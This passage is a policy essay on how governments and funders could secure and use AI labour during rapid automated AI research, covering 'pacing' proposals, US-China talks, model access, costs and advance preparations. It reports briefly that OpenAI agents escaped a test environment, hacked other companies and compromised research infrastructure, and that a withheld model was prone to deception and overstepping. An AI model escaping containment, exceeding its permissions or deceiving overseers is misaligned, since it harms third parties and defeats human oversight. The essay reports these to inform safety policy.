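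MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss other ways to slow the explosion. A country with a long lead could use some of it to be careful, though IFP puts America's current lead over China at only about eight months. Countries could also require safety tests before companies release a model, probably through an international agreement so that cautious countries don't fall behind. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest starting the explosion earlier. If researchers find more algorithmic improvements now, fewer will remain to be found in a rush later. But the early dangers would also arrive sooner, leaving people less time to prepare.

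On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also signed, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The signatories believed their companies were close to automating AI research and that AI might then improve too fast for people to understand or control.

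In an open letter quoted in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, frontier lab employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask for a pause. They said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. OpenAI endorsed the idea as a company, saying that the world might need to pace AI at some point.

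The employees' letter came a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the incident shook even Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who usually favours faster development. In September, the main lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws went further than the employees. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they urged the companies to coordinate on pacing themselves. The number and seniority of the signatories make the employees' letter good evidence that people inside the companies are worried, but it is weaker evidence that any company will slow down, since no signatory promised to.

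IFP divided the letter's argument into three claims. It found empirical support for the claim that companies are close to fully automating AI research, though the timing and the resulting speed-up remain uncertain. The other two claims are that this automation would be seriously dangerous and that building the option to pace it is a good response. These rest more on qualitative arguments, but IFP couldn't rule them out and thought they justified some preparation.

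It also found the word "pacing" too vague to guide policy, so it proposed a definition. Experts would first identify which kinds of automated research are likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move computing and staff to other work. That work could be making AI research safer or strengthening society's defences, much as Cotra wants, but it could also be selling existing AI more widely. Companies would find this easier to accept because they could keep earning money. But this might leave less AI labour for protective work than Cotra hopes, and AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

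IFP's best argument for planning now is that the alternative may be a hasty ban. If the public becomes alarmed, politicians might stop the construction of data centres altogether. This would slow dangerous research, but also deprive the ministry of computing power it needs for its own AI researchers.

### The US-China talks

Any country that slows down alone risks losing its lead, so the remedy depends heavily on the United States and China. Their delegations discussed AI at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that they planned a protocol to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. China's foreign ministry described the aim more vaguely, as helping AI contribute to "the progress of human civilization", according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls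 Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. After another summit in September, the US announced a regular AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). IFP wants the two governments to use the dialogue to develop shared guidelines for rapid AI progress and discuss how to verify an agreement.

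Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

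Bessent described the agreement in two ways. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", which might forbid a warship's automatic defences. He later said that no "major military operation" should begin without a human involved, which would allow them. "Involved" is also unclear, since it could describe a general who spends a day on a decision or an officer who has 20 seconds to object.

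In 2024, Xi and President Biden reached a similar but narrower understanding, affirming that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) says this took a year of grinding diplomacy. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that it wasn't a formal agreement. Each country already wanted to keep humans in control for its own reasons, and they negotiated only when and where to say so.

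That kind of statement can work when neither side would gain by breaking it. It is less reassuring in the competition for speed that Scharre describes, where each side might automate because it fears the other already has. Satellites can help count missiles, but they can't show whether an officer or a program would approve a launch, and a software update could change that overnight.

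## Who would have enough AI labour when it is needed?

A ministry can put thousands of AI researchers to work on a treaty only if someone sells it their labour. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that anyone outside a leading AI company could have trouble buying it. The company might keep its best systems for its own use, or charge far too much for them, because computing power that serves a customer can't also train a more powerful model.

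A developer can quickly find other uses for its chips. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work with its Astra model after early signs that the model had critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, in the training work that OpenAI analysed, the chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, and the allocation to other models rose enough to offset about 85% of that drop. During crunch time, the ministry would have to outbid uses like these for chips.

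### When companies might stop selling their best models

Cotra expects AI labour to be for sale to the public at the start of crunch time. The leading companies would probably be within a month of each other, and none seems to have an advantage that rivals can't match. A company that kept its best model to itself would lose customers to those rivals, and its investors would question the decision. She noted that OpenAI had a much bigger lead a few years earlier, which made a monopoly or duopoly seem more plausible.

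She is much less sure about what happens later, because faster growth turns a short delay into a large gap. Suppose one company follows the same path as another, a month behind. If AI research capacity doubles every year, the leader has only 6% more than the follower. If capacity doubles every month, the leader has twice as much, and if it doubles every week, about 20 times as much. This assumes that the companies don't affect each other. In practice, the follower can hire the leader's staff and study its products, although it will learn less if the leader stops releasing them.

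A company far ahead of its rivals would also have more reason for secrecy. It could give up some profit, use its AI to build better AI, and end up with as much power as a state. In the *AI 2027* scenario, the leading company releases products only slightly better than its competitors' and keeps its more capable AI for itself. Cotra pointed out that investors would dislike this plan, since the company might never pay them back.

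So far, the market looks much as she expected it to look at the start. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6 Astra by 69.9% to 65.5% on a programming benchmark, but lost to Google's Gemini 4 Carbon by 51.4% to 53.9% on business workflows. With rivals this close, withholding a good model would be expensive.

Staff at the companies still get new models before anyone else. OpenAI researchers' use of AI agents jumped in late July, and Willison (2026) guesses that this was when they got access to GPT-6 Astra, which the company released later. Mink, in *OpenAI opens the books on its AI research intern*, adds that early access gives a company time to work out how to use a model well. The ministry would have to spend part of its five weeks learning what the developer's staff already knew.

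A company may also withhold a model because it is unsafe. In September, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). Jackson (2026) explains in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do. The ministry is better off without such an adviser. But if a company gave safety as its reason and published no evidence, outsiders couldn't tell whether it was being careful or secretive. Cotra would like companies to publish their highest internal benchmark scores every three months, whether or not they release a product. This would at least show how far ahead their private models are.

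### What outsiders can use now

The ministry could buy access to Claude Fable 5.2 today. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic makes Fable available to everyone because it has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations have to apply for Mythos, and Anthropic approves them for defensive security work or life-science research.

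For most policy questions, the difference between Fable and Mythos should hardly matter. On a benchmark of scientific work by AI agents, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%. But if a foreign ministry were negotiating a treaty on biological weapons, or wanted to know how a rival might hack the inspectors' equipment, Fable's safeguards could hinder the work. With Mythos, Anthropic by default keeps users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring, which the ministry may not like because the data could include its negotiating limits. Anthropic is planning a form of monitoring that leaves the data on the customer's own systems.

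A government can also cut off access to AI labour. In June 2026, the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for every customer, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), the company said the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic later restored Mythos 5 to some American organisations with the government's approval.

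For most governments, the most serious supply problem may be losing access to AI models, which isn't one of the two that Cotra describes. A ministry outside the United States could lose its AI researchers in the third of the five weeks, however much it was willing to pay. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so the ministry could have continued with a weaker model, but it would have had to repeat some of its checks on that model.

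Open-weight models offer some protection against losing access to AI. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone with enough chips can run a copy that nobody can withdraw. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the most advanced models within a year. Larger open models need more chips but should trail by less. However, the same delay leaves a model further behind when progress is faster. At ten times the normal pace, a model six months behind lacks five years of ordinary progress, so an open model that is a good substitute today could be a poor one during an intelligence explosion unless its developers speed up too.

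### What a billion dollars would buy

OpenAI's researchers give some idea of how much AI a skilled person can use when someone else pays for it. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at list prices, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. In November, OpenAI put the median at $2,400. This rapid increase fits Emberson's finding in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

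| Level of use | Cost per person per day | People $1 billion would supply for a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI median, mid-August | $600 | 4,570 |
| OpenAI median, reported in November | $2,400 | 1,140 |
| OpenAI's heaviest-using tenth, mid-August | $7,000 | 390 |
| November median, if prices rose fivefold | $12,000 | 230 |

A billion dollars is a lot for a charitable funder, but it would supply only about 1,140 people for a year at the November level of $2,400 a day each. If use at OpenAI doubled three more times, the same sum would let only about 140 people match its researchers' use. The ministry would need much less money because its emergency is short. AI use by six analysts, at $2,400 a day each for 35 days, would cost about $504,000.

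These figures measure what the AI would cost an outsider, not what it costs OpenAI to run or how much useful work it does. OpenAI's researchers also use agents heavily for code, which software can test. A policy analyst might not find $2,400 worth of useful work for an AI each day, or have time to check the results.

List prices have been falling. In June, Fable 5 cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Releases Claude ‘Fable 5’ Publicly, Keeps Mythos 5 for Select Partners*. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) Fable 5.2 costs $8 and $40. Epoch AI found that the price of a given level of performance fell more than tenfold from April 2023 to March 2025.

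So today's abilities will probably be cheap by crunch time, but the ministry's rivals would be using newer ones, and using them more. At OpenAI, median use, valued at list prices, rose fourfold in about three months, while the price of Anthropic's top public model fell by only a fifth in five months. An outsider trying to keep up could face a rising bill even without the shortage that Cotra fears.

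### How funders could prepare

The shift from salaries to computing that Cotra expects would be large, since more than 80% of Open Philanthropy's grant money went to human salaries at the time of her interview. She suggested that the organisation separately track its spending on AI for grantees, to see whether it is rising as fast as AI's abilities. A funder that spends 2% of its budget on AI and wants to reach 64% in five years has to double that share every year.

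The funder also needs to know what AI can do for it. Cotra would repeatedly test whether AI can do the work of particular grantees, including Forethought and organisations that study AI safety or policy. If AI proved especially good at mathematical research, the funder could move its technical grants towards more mathematical projects before crunch time.

A funder could hedge against a jump in the price of computing by holding assets that gain value when that price rises. If the price rises fivefold, $1 billion in cash can supply 230 people for a year instead of 1,140. If the funder had put $400 million of that money into assets that rose in step with the price of computing, it would have $2.6 billion and could supply about 590. If the price halved instead, those assets would lose half their value, but because computing would be cheaper, the remaining $800 million could still supply about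 1,830 people.

Real assets would track the price less closely. Cotra mentioned shares in Nvidia and other companies exposed to AI, but their prices depend on expected profits as well as on today's shortage of chips. They could rise years before crunch time or collapse during a war. A funder with much of its money in Nvidia would also lose heavily if governments slowed AI development, a policy it might otherwise want to support.

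Owning chips is a more direct hedge. The funder could rent them to businesses in ordinary times and take them back for protective work in crunch time. It would still need a model to run on them, and Cotra said it might have to make a deal with a developer to get the latest one. The developer would have to let the model, its most valuable secret, run on the funder's machines, and it would be least willing to do that when it was trying to protect a lead. Without a deal, the funder would have plenty of computing power but only an open-weight model to run on it.

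Wiblin worried that a funder with enough money might still hesitate to spend it. If it spent $10 billion on a false alarm, it would have nothing left for the real intelligence explosion. Cotra agreed that this was plausible. She thought the decision would be easier if AI had already transformed the funder, perhaps giving its AI team the equivalent of 1,000 staff instead of 45. The worrying case is one where AI is superb at mathematics and technical safety research but still bad at grant-making, because the people making the decision would then see little evidence in their own work that it was time to spend the money.

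### How much labour companies would give to protective work

AI companies will have far more AI labour than any funder, so the share they give to protective work may matter more than what outsiders can buy. Cotra said OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI to help make later AI safe, but that none had given a figure for how much of their AI or human labour would go to it.

The 100 out of 100,000 in her example might still be more safety researchers than a company had before. But if the number of safety researchers doubled while AI progress became ten times faster, the company would do a fifth as much safety work for each capability advance. Moving another 900 of the 100,000 to safety would make the safety team ten times larger while taking less than 1% of the labour from everything else. Competition is therefore a poor reason to keep only 100 on safety, even though it would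 make moving half the labour difficult.

Cotra doubts that a large corporation could make such a large change suddenly. She would prefer companies to raise the share gradually as their AI improves, and to report how they divide human labour, AI labour and model training between safety and capabilities.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a team working on the control of superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI had never delivered the computing power. Even a company that kept such a promise might give little, because the amount is fixed. If a company's computing power grows 2.5-fold each year, 20% of this year's total is only about 1.3% of the total three years later. A useful commitment would have to be a share of whatever computing power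 the company has at the time.

In its September 2026 report, OpenAI described an automated AI researcher as a potential automated safety researcher too, and said it was working to scale safety alongside capabilities, but it did not say what share of its resources would go to safety. The report shows that priorities can change quickly after a security incident. Between 20 July and 6 August, after agents had compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure, most of the chips used for reinforcement-learning experiments on Astra-class models went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements. But OpenAI had paused much of its other training, so this was a large share of a much smaller total. The work also protected OpenAI's own systems, so a ministry can't expect a similar effort on treaties.

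Cotra thinks companies may find two other uses of AI labour more attractive than protective work. A few leaders might want to use it to gain power for themselves. More mundanely, companies may use their AI to make whatever people want to buy, and people spend little on pandemic defence or moral philosophy.

### What unequal access does to accountability

Suppose a company uses an AI system that its regulator can't access to write 2,000 pages arguing that the company's next model is safe. The regulator's older model might find the simple mistakes but miss the serious ones, and procurement rules may prevent the regulator from using even the newest model on the market. The regulator's staff would have to trust the company or reject whatever they couldn't follow.

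Unequal AI advisers could also prevent agreements between states. If a draft treaty has ten loopholes, and the leading state's AI finds nine while its rival's finds six, the leading state knows of at least three that its rival has missed. If the rival suspects this, it may refuse to sign anything complicated, even a treaty that would benefit both. The leading state might therefore gain by sharing its adviser, but the rival would have to believe that nobody had tampered with it.

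Similar problems arise within one country. If only the cabinet has the best AI adviser, a minister can tell parliament that thousands of automated researchers support her treaty, and neither the opposition nor the press can repeat the analysis. Cotra prefers public disclosure about AI progress for a related reason. An agency with 10 or even 50 people might not interpret the evidence fast enough or persuade anyone to listen, whereas outside experts could examine published evidence and change their minds in public.

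Jackson thinks OpenAI was probably right to scrap GPT-6.1 Astra but objects to a private company making that decision. But moving the decision to a government doesn't guarantee more accountability. In June, one government cut off foreigners' access to two models without giving the developer a detailed reason, and customers in other countries had no vote.

The main argument against wide access is that the same systems can help people do terrible things. Anthropic says that people could create cyberattacks or dangerous weapons with models as capable as Mythos Preview, an earlier restricted model. If a developer published such a model's weights, criminals could remove its safeguards, and nobody could recall the copies. This is a strong argument against releasing the weights of the most dangerous models, but a weaker one against selling policy advice, because Fable shows that a developer can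 block much of the dangerous help and still offer nearly all of the model's general ability.

Some policy skills are harder to separate from misuse. An AI that finds loopholes for a ministry can also find them for a government that intends to cheat, and the two requests may be identical. A developer could restrict such work to vetted users, as Anthropic already does with Mythos, and include regulators, parliaments and courts among them. But the company would then be choosing who could check its own claims, so a law would have to set the criteria for access.

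## What has to be prepared in advance?

A law that gave the ministry access to the best AI model would not help much if security rules stopped its officials from showing the model secret documents. Changing those rules could take far longer than five weeks, as could most other preparations for using AI labour well. The table lists these preparations roughly by lead time, longest first. The times are guesses, and several preparations could go on at once.

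| Preparation | Lead time | Who can do it | How to tell it is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with policy ideas | Several years | Researchers, journalists, politicians, diplomats | Officials in both countries can explain a proposed treaty and the main objection to it |
| A capable technical agency | Two to four years | Legislature, government | It can assess a new model and brief a minister within a week |
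| Records of good policy work | One to five years | Ministries, research institutes | A model does better on new problems when it can use them |
| Rules for an AI adviser's conduct | One to three years | AI companies, legislators, lawyers | Outsiders can predict how the adviser will answer a difficult request |
| Secure access | One to two years | Ministries, security agencies, AI companies | Officials can use a new model on secret files within weeks of its release |
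| Practised staff | Six months to a year | Ministries | Staff find most of the errors that someone plants in AI briefs |
| Grading schemes | A few months | Policy experts, AI evaluators | Separate graders agree, and well-written bad advice scores badly |
| Self-contained tasks | Weeks to months | Analysts | Two teams with the same instructions get matching results |

### Ideas and institutions

Getting leaders used to an idea such as a US-China treaty to slow AI may be the slowest preparation. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that it takes years, and the recent history of "pacing" AI development roughly fits her estimate. *Coordinated Pausing* proposed a version for companies in 2023, but AI companies' employees didn't publish their open letter until July 2026. IFP now describes pacing as a relatively popular idea, though the word is still vague, so people can become familiar with a slogan without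 agreeing on what it would require.

Draft treaties would help, as would exercises in which officials from rival countries negotiate one. Wiblin suggested planning the diplomats' meetings ahead of time too, though he admitted it sounded a bit crazy. To find out whether any of this had worked, a researcher could ask 50 officials and legislators in each country what such a treaty would limit and how inspectors would check compliance. At this stage, their understanding matters more than their support, because someone who opposes the treaty but understands it can still negotiate over it.

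Building a government agency also takes years. IFP wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's centre for evaluating AI, at least $84 million a year. It earlier recommended the same budget for a staff of 184. If they all used as much AI as OpenAI's median researcher, at $2,400 a day each, the bill over 250 working days would be about $110 million, which is more than the budget. IFP expects that responding to automated AI research would take much more than $84 million a year.

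IFP considers CAISI's autonomy more important than its size. It wants the centre to have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official, to place staff inside AI companies, and to pay companies for priority safety and security work. Other agencies would use CAISI's evaluations to manage the risks they know best, such as financial risks for the Treasury. Intelligence agencies would track Chinese AI companies and warn the government if their work became dangerous.

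Besides triggers agreed in advance, IFP wants CAISI to write guidelines on how much human oversight automated research needs and how companies should divide resources between safety and capabilities. IFP isn't asking anyone to commit to these guidelines. It thinks the main benefit would be that government and industry would have planned together for the "day after" a sudden jump in AI abilities.

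IFP proposes that CAISI and industry build test sites for verification hardware, hold prize competitions paid for by philanthropists, and organise the construction of a data centre that outsiders can fully verify. A treaty that depends on such equipment can't work until the equipment exists, even if an AI can draft the text in an hour. IFP chose measures that would be useful even if automated AI research proved unlikely, so less would be wasted by starting too early.

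### Records of good work

A finished memo is a poor example for an AI to learn from, because it leaves out most of the work. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest in their Forethought paper that working notes and conversations should also be collected. A useful record of treaty advice would contain the minister's original question, the version the analysts chose to answer, the options they dropped and why, the reviewers' comments and the final advice. Years later, someone would add what happened. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt also suggest collecting known mistakes, which could help developers build AI that stops people from making similar ones.

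A ministry can collect these examples only as fast as it gives advice, so one that gives 40 pieces of treaty advice a year needs five years to collect 200. Analysts can't reliably reconstruct their notes afterwards, because they will have forgotten many of the options they dropped. The ministry should therefore start keeping records before it knows exactly how a model will use them.

A few small programmes are working on related problems. Cosmos Institute's *Announcing 80 new Cosmos grantees* lists a tool that helps experts map and share their tacit judgement, and a strategy game that tests how people can contest AI-assisted lawmaking. According to *AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners*, Cosmos also runs a grant programme that gives people 90 days to build a prototype and has backed more than 100 projects. The first winners received between $1,000 and $10,000 each (*Introducing the First Cohort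 of AI x Truth-Seeking Grant Winners*). Even at $10,000 each, 100 projects would cost only $1 million. A $10,000 grant can pay for a demonstration, but hardly for a product that a ministry would trust with secret files.

### Rules for an adviser

Suppose a developer has told an AI to obey both the US Constitution and the president, and the president orders something that may be unconstitutional. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how confident the AI should have to be that the order is unconstitutional before it refuses. They want people to settle such questions ahead of time.

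One approach is to compare how bad the two possible mistakes would be. If helping with an unconstitutional order is nine times as bad as refusing a constitutional one, the AI should refuse whenever it thinks the chance of a violation is above 10%, the point at which the expected harms are equal (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1).

A threshold that low would block many lawful orders in an emergency, when leaders often use powers that no court has examined. Instead of simply helping or refusing, an adviser could explain the legal doubts and suggest an alternative, or help only once the government's lawyers had given a written opinion. But a leader who chose those lawyers could probably get the opinion.

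MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI systems might refuse to help with extreme attempts to gain power even when these are legal. This could stop a leader who first changes the law to make a power grab legal. It would also let whoever writes the AI's rules obstruct an elected government, which is a strong reason to publish the rules and debate them early. MacAskill and Moorhouse think nearly everyone in the United States might now agree that no small group should be able to take complete control. But as it becomes clearer who could take control, those people will have more reason to resist restrictions.

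OpenAI and Anthropic already publish documents describing how their models should behave. IFP thinks making such disclosure compulsory would require new legislation beyond the transparency bills already before Congress. AI researchers could also pressure companies by refusing to work for those that cross certain lines. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that researchers will lose most of this influence once AI can do their jobs.

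Lawyers from opposing parties could test whether the rules are ready by writing 100 difficult requests, predicting the adviser's answers from the published rules, and comparing those predictions with its actual answers. They should send each request once in the name of each party's leader. If the answers depend on the party, the adviser isn't following its rules. Reliable rules would also help with treaties, because a government could better judge the threat from a rival's AI if it could verify how that AI would behave.

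### Access and practice

In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote that American and British civil servants in sensitive jobs couldn't easily use the most powerful public AI models. Cotra later warned 80,000 Hours that red tape could leave regulators with the equivalent of "horses and buggies" while the companies they regulate had much faster AI tools.

Governments can change their security requirements or waive some. MacAskill and Moorhouse also suggest confidentiality agreements with the main developers that cover future models. If each model needs a nine-month review and a better one comes out every three months, officials will always be about three models behind. A ministry could instead approve the secure system once and do a shorter check on each new model, though this is more likely to miss something.

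Preparation also takes less time if some of the steps overlap. Suppose secure access takes 12 months, staff training takes six and a trial on secret files takes three. Done one after another, they take 21 months. If staff train on public documents while secure access is being set up, the ministry is ready in 15 months.

The training should include practice at finding mistakes. For example, a ministry could give each analyst 20 AI-written briefs, ten of them with a planted error, and count both the errors the analyst finds and the sound briefs the analyst rejects. The second count is needed because an analyst could catch every error by rejecting all 20 briefs. Staff would need to repeat the exercise with new models, which may make different mistakes.

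### Grading schemes and tasks

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt point out that grading schemes give developers scores to compete over as well as to train on. A funder might achieve more by offering a prize for better benchmarks than by paying for data directly.

A grading scheme for treaty advice might give marks for finding a planted loophole, stating the strongest objection and identifying which fact would reverse the recommendation. Its designers should test it on well-written memos with serious errors and on clumsy memos with sound advice. If the well-written ones score higher, training on the scheme would mostly teach AI to write well. If three experts each spend two hours on each of 200 tasks, this work will take 1,200 hours, as much as the ministry's six analysts work in five weeks.

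Analysts can also make their own work easier to automate. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt recommend choosing tasks that come up often, have clear inputs and outputs, and are within AI's reach. For example, analysts could ask an AI to look through 80 treaties, quote each withdrawal clause and record the notice period, rather than give it a vague task like "Advise us on exit rules." Two teams could test these instructions by following them separately. If one team counts the notice period from a state's announcement and the other from the day the other parties receive it, the instructions should specify which date to use.

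### What a few months could change

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt admit that nobody is likely to bring a useful AI application forward by decades, and that the most profitable ones may arrive only weeks or months sooner. They argue that a few months could still change which capability comes first.

Suppose AI that can hide a data centre arrives anywhere from a year before to a year after AI that can find one, with every gap equally likely. Getting the detection AI four months earlier would change which comes first in one case out of six. If faster progress reduced the gap to at most two months either way, the same four months would put detection first every time instead of half the time.

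This assumes that the four-month gain lasts through the acceleration. If people gained the time by writing software that AI could later write in a day, the advantage would disappear just when it was needed. Gains from having experts' grades, security approvals or records of real negotiations would last longer, because AI can't quickly produce substitutes for these.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt have other reasons for wanting about 30% of people working on existential risk to focus on such tools. They think these people could direct much more AI labour than they could match with their own work, and that few others have tried. Many people can build tools at the same time, whereas political work often means competing for influence over the same few decisions. They think more than half the field could reasonably work on related projects once the tools become really important.

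80,000 Hours' *Using AI to enhance societal decision making* more cautiously recommends that perhaps a few hundred more people work in the field, because it is immature and some projects could do harm. How far this differs from 30% depends on the size of the field, since 300 people would be 30% of 1,000 but 6% of 5,000. Either number would have to include people who can approve a model for secret files, because outside researchers can write grading schemes but can't give that approval.

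### Obsolete tools and faster AI

Better general models could make much of this work unnecessary. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) gives the example of deep learning, which made earlier methods of translation software obsolete. Companies may also build the same tools for profit, or AI may later make them cheaply. Forethought therefore expects high-quality datasets to be a safer investment than software built around one model.

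80,000 Hours replies that the market leaves gaps. Traders will pay for financial forecasts, but there is much less commercial demand for tools that help people reason about ethics. New technology can also go unused for a long time. Researchers had proved the technology behind the mRNA covid vaccines by the mid-2000s, but the vaccines didn't arrive until late 2020. Once the world urgently needed them, they came within a year, so demand can shorten the delay a great deal. But an intelligence explosion might not leave even a year.

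For each project, the ministry can ask whether a much better model would still need it. Such a model would still need permission to read secret files and a record of why the cabinet rejected an earlier treaty, but it probably wouldn't need 30 pages of instructions on how to read a treaty.

The work might also speed up AI in general. Forethought thinks this effect would be very small for negotiation tools because they are far from core AI research. They might add to the excitement that attracts investment, but they would draw talented people away from other AI work. Tools that automate research are riskier because their methods may spread to other fields. Forethought would treat any such acceleration as a harm and weigh it against the benefit of having the tool sooner. 80,000 Hours adds that building better forecasters might make AI better at planning, which could help it disempower people.

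Grading schemes for strategy carry some of this risk. A scheme that teaches AI to find terms a rival will accept may also teach it to manipulate the rival, and any developer could train on a published version. The ministry could keep its tasks secret, but then developers couldn't use them to improve the models it buys. Sharing them with one or two trusted developers may be a reasonable compromise.

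### Tools that officials ignore

The objection with the most evidence is that decision-makers may not use good tools. Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz (*Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis*, 2022) interviewed national security professionals about forecasts that combine many people's predictions. These forecasts are often more accurate than traditional intelligence analysis, but American intelligence agencies had not systematically used them in their reports. Samotin and colleagues found three main barriers: bureaucratic politics, decision-makers' lack of interest in probabilities, and lack of knowledge about the forecasting platforms.

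The executive director of the Swift Centre for Applied Forecasting, a former UK Treasury adviser, writes in *Why forecasting fails decision makers* that some ministers couldn't read a graph properly, and that if officials put a percentage in their advice, a senior colleague or the minister's private office would probably send it back as too technical. The British government and the US intelligence community have both closed their internal forecasting markets.

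According to the director, funders spent tens of millions of dollars on platforms and reports that few decision-makers used, while nobody would fund forecasting workshops for the team that trains Britain's 50,000 policy officials, which was interested in them. The Swift Centre runs such workshops, so the director has an interest in this argument, but the argument fits the barriers that Samotin and colleagues found.

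*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* argues that funders who back forecasting in the hope of a huge payoff should stop if none appears. Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund has been inactive since 30 March 2026, though the organization still makes important forecasting grants through other funds. Governments rarely reveal which forecasts influenced a secret decision, so critics can't see every success, but secret successes also can't persuade other officials to try forecasting.

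AI advisers have an advantage over forecasting platforms because they can write the memos that officials already use. The Swift Centre's director thinks the real goal is a better-reasoned memo. People building AI forecasting tools told the director that users wanted help finding the right questions more than they wanted a probability.

The US transport department's plans for Gemini show that officials can be eager to use AI when it saves time. They may therefore adopt tools that produce documents quickly but ignore those that challenge policies they like. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that officials could already get better advice from impartial experts, but often choose advisers for loyalty, personal connections and ideology.

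The ministry could find out early whether its officials would use such a tool by trying it on decisions they already have to make. Before a meeting on export licences, each analyst could write down the chance that tighter rules would slow the rival, and the AI could give its own estimate. If two analysts were 40 percentage points apart, they could start the meeting by working out why. The Swift Centre's director thinks exposing such disagreements is more valuable than making a forecast slightly more accurate. After a year, the ministry could count how many decisions this had changed. If it hadn't changed any, a more accurate tool probably wouldn't help.
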